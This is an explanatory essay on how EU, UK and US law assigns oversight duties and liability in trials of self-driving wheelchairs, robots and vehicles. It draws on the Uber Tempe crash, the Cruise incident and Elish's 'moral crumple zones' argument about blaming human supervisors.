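Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, and override it. They must also be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

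A button that stops a wheelchair halfway across a road may not meet that requirement. The company that designs the system also has a duty to solve this problem, whereas the British code makes the supervisor responsible for the vehicle's safe operation. Under Article 26, whoever uses a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

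Article 60 covers tests of high-risk systems in real-world conditions. The company needs an approved plan, informed consent from the people taking part and qualified overseers. A test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. That requirement suits software that rejects loan applications better than it suits a self-driving device, whose decisions can cause a collision that nobody can reverse.

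Neither article clearly applies to the devices in this field, despite the mention of a stop button. Under the 2024 text, a product containing AI counts as high-risk if it falls under certain EU product laws and needs an independent safety assessment. A self-driving wheelchair is a medical device if its maker intends it to compensate for a disability. But powered wheelchairs normally belong to the lowest risk class, whose makers assess their own products, and software that drives a device belongs to the same class as the device. An ordinary self-driving wheelchair would therefore probably fall outside Article 14, although a feature such as monitoring the rider's heart could move it into a higher class.

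The Act classes cars and shuttles under EU type approval as high-risk but exempts them from Article 14. The European Commission only has to take the article's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Article 60 covered neither group in 2024, because it applied only to a separate list of uses such as recruitment and credit scoring.

The EU amended the Act in 2026. The Commission had proposed in November 2025 to delay the duties for high-risk systems, extend Article 60 to products such as medical devices and machinery, and create a separate testing route for vehicles under type approval. Those changes would affect testing more than the design of a wheelchair's stop control. An organiser has to check the adopted wording before relying on any of them.

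For delivery robots, the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 is more directly useful. From January 2027, it will require autonomous mobile machinery to have a supervisory function where relevant. This function will let a supervisor stop or start the machine remotely, or move it to a safe position, but only while they can see the area in which it moves, directly or through cameras. The rule therefore addresses both robots that lack a remote stop and supervisors in a control room who press "continue" without looking.

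### When a trial needs ethics approval

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a systematic study of a device's safety or performance in people counts as a clinical investigation. It can't go ahead if an ethics committee has given a negative opinion valid for the whole country. The committee examines whether the expected benefits justify the risks, participants understand what they are agreeing to, and they can withdraw without losing anything.

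The maker's stated purpose can therefore decide whether a trial needs this review. If a company offers a chair to anyone tired of walking through an airport, the chair may not be a medical device. If the company offers the same chair to people who can't walk, the trial probably becomes a clinical investigation. Both trials would use the same corridor and software, but riders who can't walk are more likely to get hurt in a sudden stop.

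An ethics committee is useful for questions that a road authority might not ask, such as who can stop the ride on behalf of someone who doesn't speak. But it usually protects people by requiring their consent, and the people walking past the chair haven't given it. The ethics approval that Fowler requires partly fills this gap, because it applies whether or not the device is medical.

### Two people responsible for the same ride

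In its 2023 code, the UK government makes the organiser responsible for running the trial safely and the supervisor responsible for the safe operation of the vehicle "at all times". These duties overlap. Suppose an organiser has an attendant walk beside a self-driving wheelchair for four hours without a break, and in the fourth hour the attendant fails to notice a child. A court can find both at fault, because the attendant failed to keep watch and the organiser set up a shift in which that was likely.

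The two duties are best read together as making the supervisor responsible for using the controls properly and the organiser responsible for whether proper use is enough to keep the trial safe. The organiser chooses the route, speed, shift length, training and stop control. A supervisor can end a ride or refuse to start a shift, but can't make the brakes stronger. If the chair needs 3.4 metres to stop and the child appears 2 metres away, no supervisor can ensure "safe operation at all times" by pressing the stop button.

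In English civil law, an employer normally has to pay for its employees' negligence at work, so someone injured in a trial can claim from the company. Criminal liability is personal, and a supervisor on a road can be charged with careless driving for a few seconds of inattention. A company can commit corporate manslaughter in the UK only if the way its senior managers organised its activities was a substantial part of a gross breach of duty.

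Removing the supervisor can change who is liable. According to the UK government's guidance for the emergency services, *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), a safety driver who controls or oversees a vehicle is expected to be liable as its driver. If nobody oversees the vehicle, or remote staff give help that doesn't amount to driving, liability may fall to the company. If the same software mistake caused one shuttle to hit a cyclist on the last day with a safety driver and another to do so the next day without one, the police would have a driver to question only in the first case.

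The need for a supervisor also affects how an injured passenger or cyclist can get compensation. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, an insurer can be directly liable when a vehicle on the government's list causes an accident while driving itself. The UK government notes that a vehicle counts as "driving itself" only if nobody needs to monitor it. Someone hurt by a prototype that needs a supervisor therefore usually has to show that a person was negligent or a product was defective. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will protect the person in charge of an approved self-driving car from prosecution for how the car drives, but a trial supervisor won't have that protection.

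California holds companies partly responsible. Since July 2026, police there have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a vehicle in self-driving mode appears to break a traffic law. The manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech. It would have to explain why its vehicle ran a red light, for example, but the notice doesn't determine who would be guilty if someone died.

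Who is held responsible depends on records. Under the British code, the device should log who or what was in control and the time of every intervention, and keep at least 30 seconds of data from before an incident and 15 seconds from after it. Such a log can show that a supervisor pressed the button 1.2 seconds after a child came into view, but not that they were in the fourth hour of a shift or that nobody had ever tested whether they could catch a staged failure. The organiser has to keep records of shifts and tests as well, but has less reason to, because they may count against it.

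### The prosecution after Tempe

Arizona prosecutors considered both the company and the operator after Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018. The local county attorney's office had a conflict of interest, so it passed the decision about Uber to neighbouring Yavapai County. In March 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk announced that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. She gave no detailed reasons in her letter, but recommended further expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

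A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers had argued that she was only listening to the television show, and that the phone she was looking at showed work messages. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial jury considered that account or Uber's share of the blame. Uber had settled with members of the victim's family within weeks of the crash.

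The NTSB criticised Uber, the operator and, for weak oversight, Arizona's transport department, but only one of the three was convicted of a crime. The two results don't contradict each other, because the NTSB investigates causes to prevent accidents and doesn't decide guilt.

One likely reason is that the evidence against her was so concentrated. Prosecutors had phone records and a video of her looking down, whereas Uber's failings consisted of many decisions by different people over months. None of those decisions alone made the crash inevitable, and some had defensible reasons.

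Authorities can act against a company even when its vehicle has no operator to charge. After a driverless Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, California suspended the company's driverless permits within weeks. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for giving federal investigators a false report about the crash. The criminal case did not address how the car had injured the pedestrian.

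### Elish's argument and the case for personal duties

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human in an automated system can take the blame for a failure even with little control over what happened. She names this pattern after the crumple zone in a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the automated system, blaming the human instead protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

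Elish developed the idea from earlier accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The airliner's speed sensors iced up, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots then stalled the plane. Elish accepts that people in such cases make real mistakes, but she objects that public accounts concentrate on the last person to touch the controls and pay less attention to how the design shaped that person's situation.

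The Tempe operator only partly fits this description. She had real control over the outcome, because she had a brake pedal and an attentive person would probably have stopped in time. She also chose to have a show playing, but she didn't choose to work alone or to have the car's emergency braking held back. The operator of the Toyota bus in Tokyo, whom police blamed for the collision, is a closer match. He was looking around, but he couldn't steer, and guides were pressing operators to keep moving.

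The case for personal duties is that a supervisor who can't get into trouble has less reason to pay attention. Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some volunteers in a flight simulation that they would have to justify either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These volunteers missed fewer of the problems that the automation failed to report than volunteers who didn't have to justify either.

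But having to explain a decision to an experimenter an hour later is very different from facing possible prosecution years later. Even the threat of dismissal didn't keep Uber's operators off their phones, probably because managers rarely checked. A modest penalty for nearly every lapse would deter operators more than a prison sentence that is almost never imposed.

Punishment also influences only what people can choose to do. A supervisor can choose to put the phone away, hold the transmitter and report being too tired to work, but can't prevent every daydream or guarantee noticing within a third of a second that a chair hasn't begun to brake. The Volvo drivers who hit an obstacle while looking straight at it weren't being lazy, and threatening them would not have helped them know what the car had failed to detect.

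It is therefore fair to hold a supervisor to the duties that a person can keep up throughout a shift, and to hold the organiser responsible for the rest. A useful test after an accident is to put several other trained supervisors in the same situation on a closed course, using a dummy, with the same controls and after the same number of uneventful hours. If nearly all of them stop the device, the supervisor on duty bears some responsibility for the accident. If half of them hit the dummy, the organiser should have known that its safeguard worked only half the time.

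Heavy personal blame also discourages supervisors from reporting near misses, which they are often the only people to know about. A supervisor who expects an admission to reach the police has good reason to leave it out of the log. Airlines have dealt with this for decades by protecting crews who report honest mistakes, while still punishing recklessness. A trial organiser can likewise promise not to dismiss staff who report honest mistakes, but it can't promise that they won't be prosecuted.
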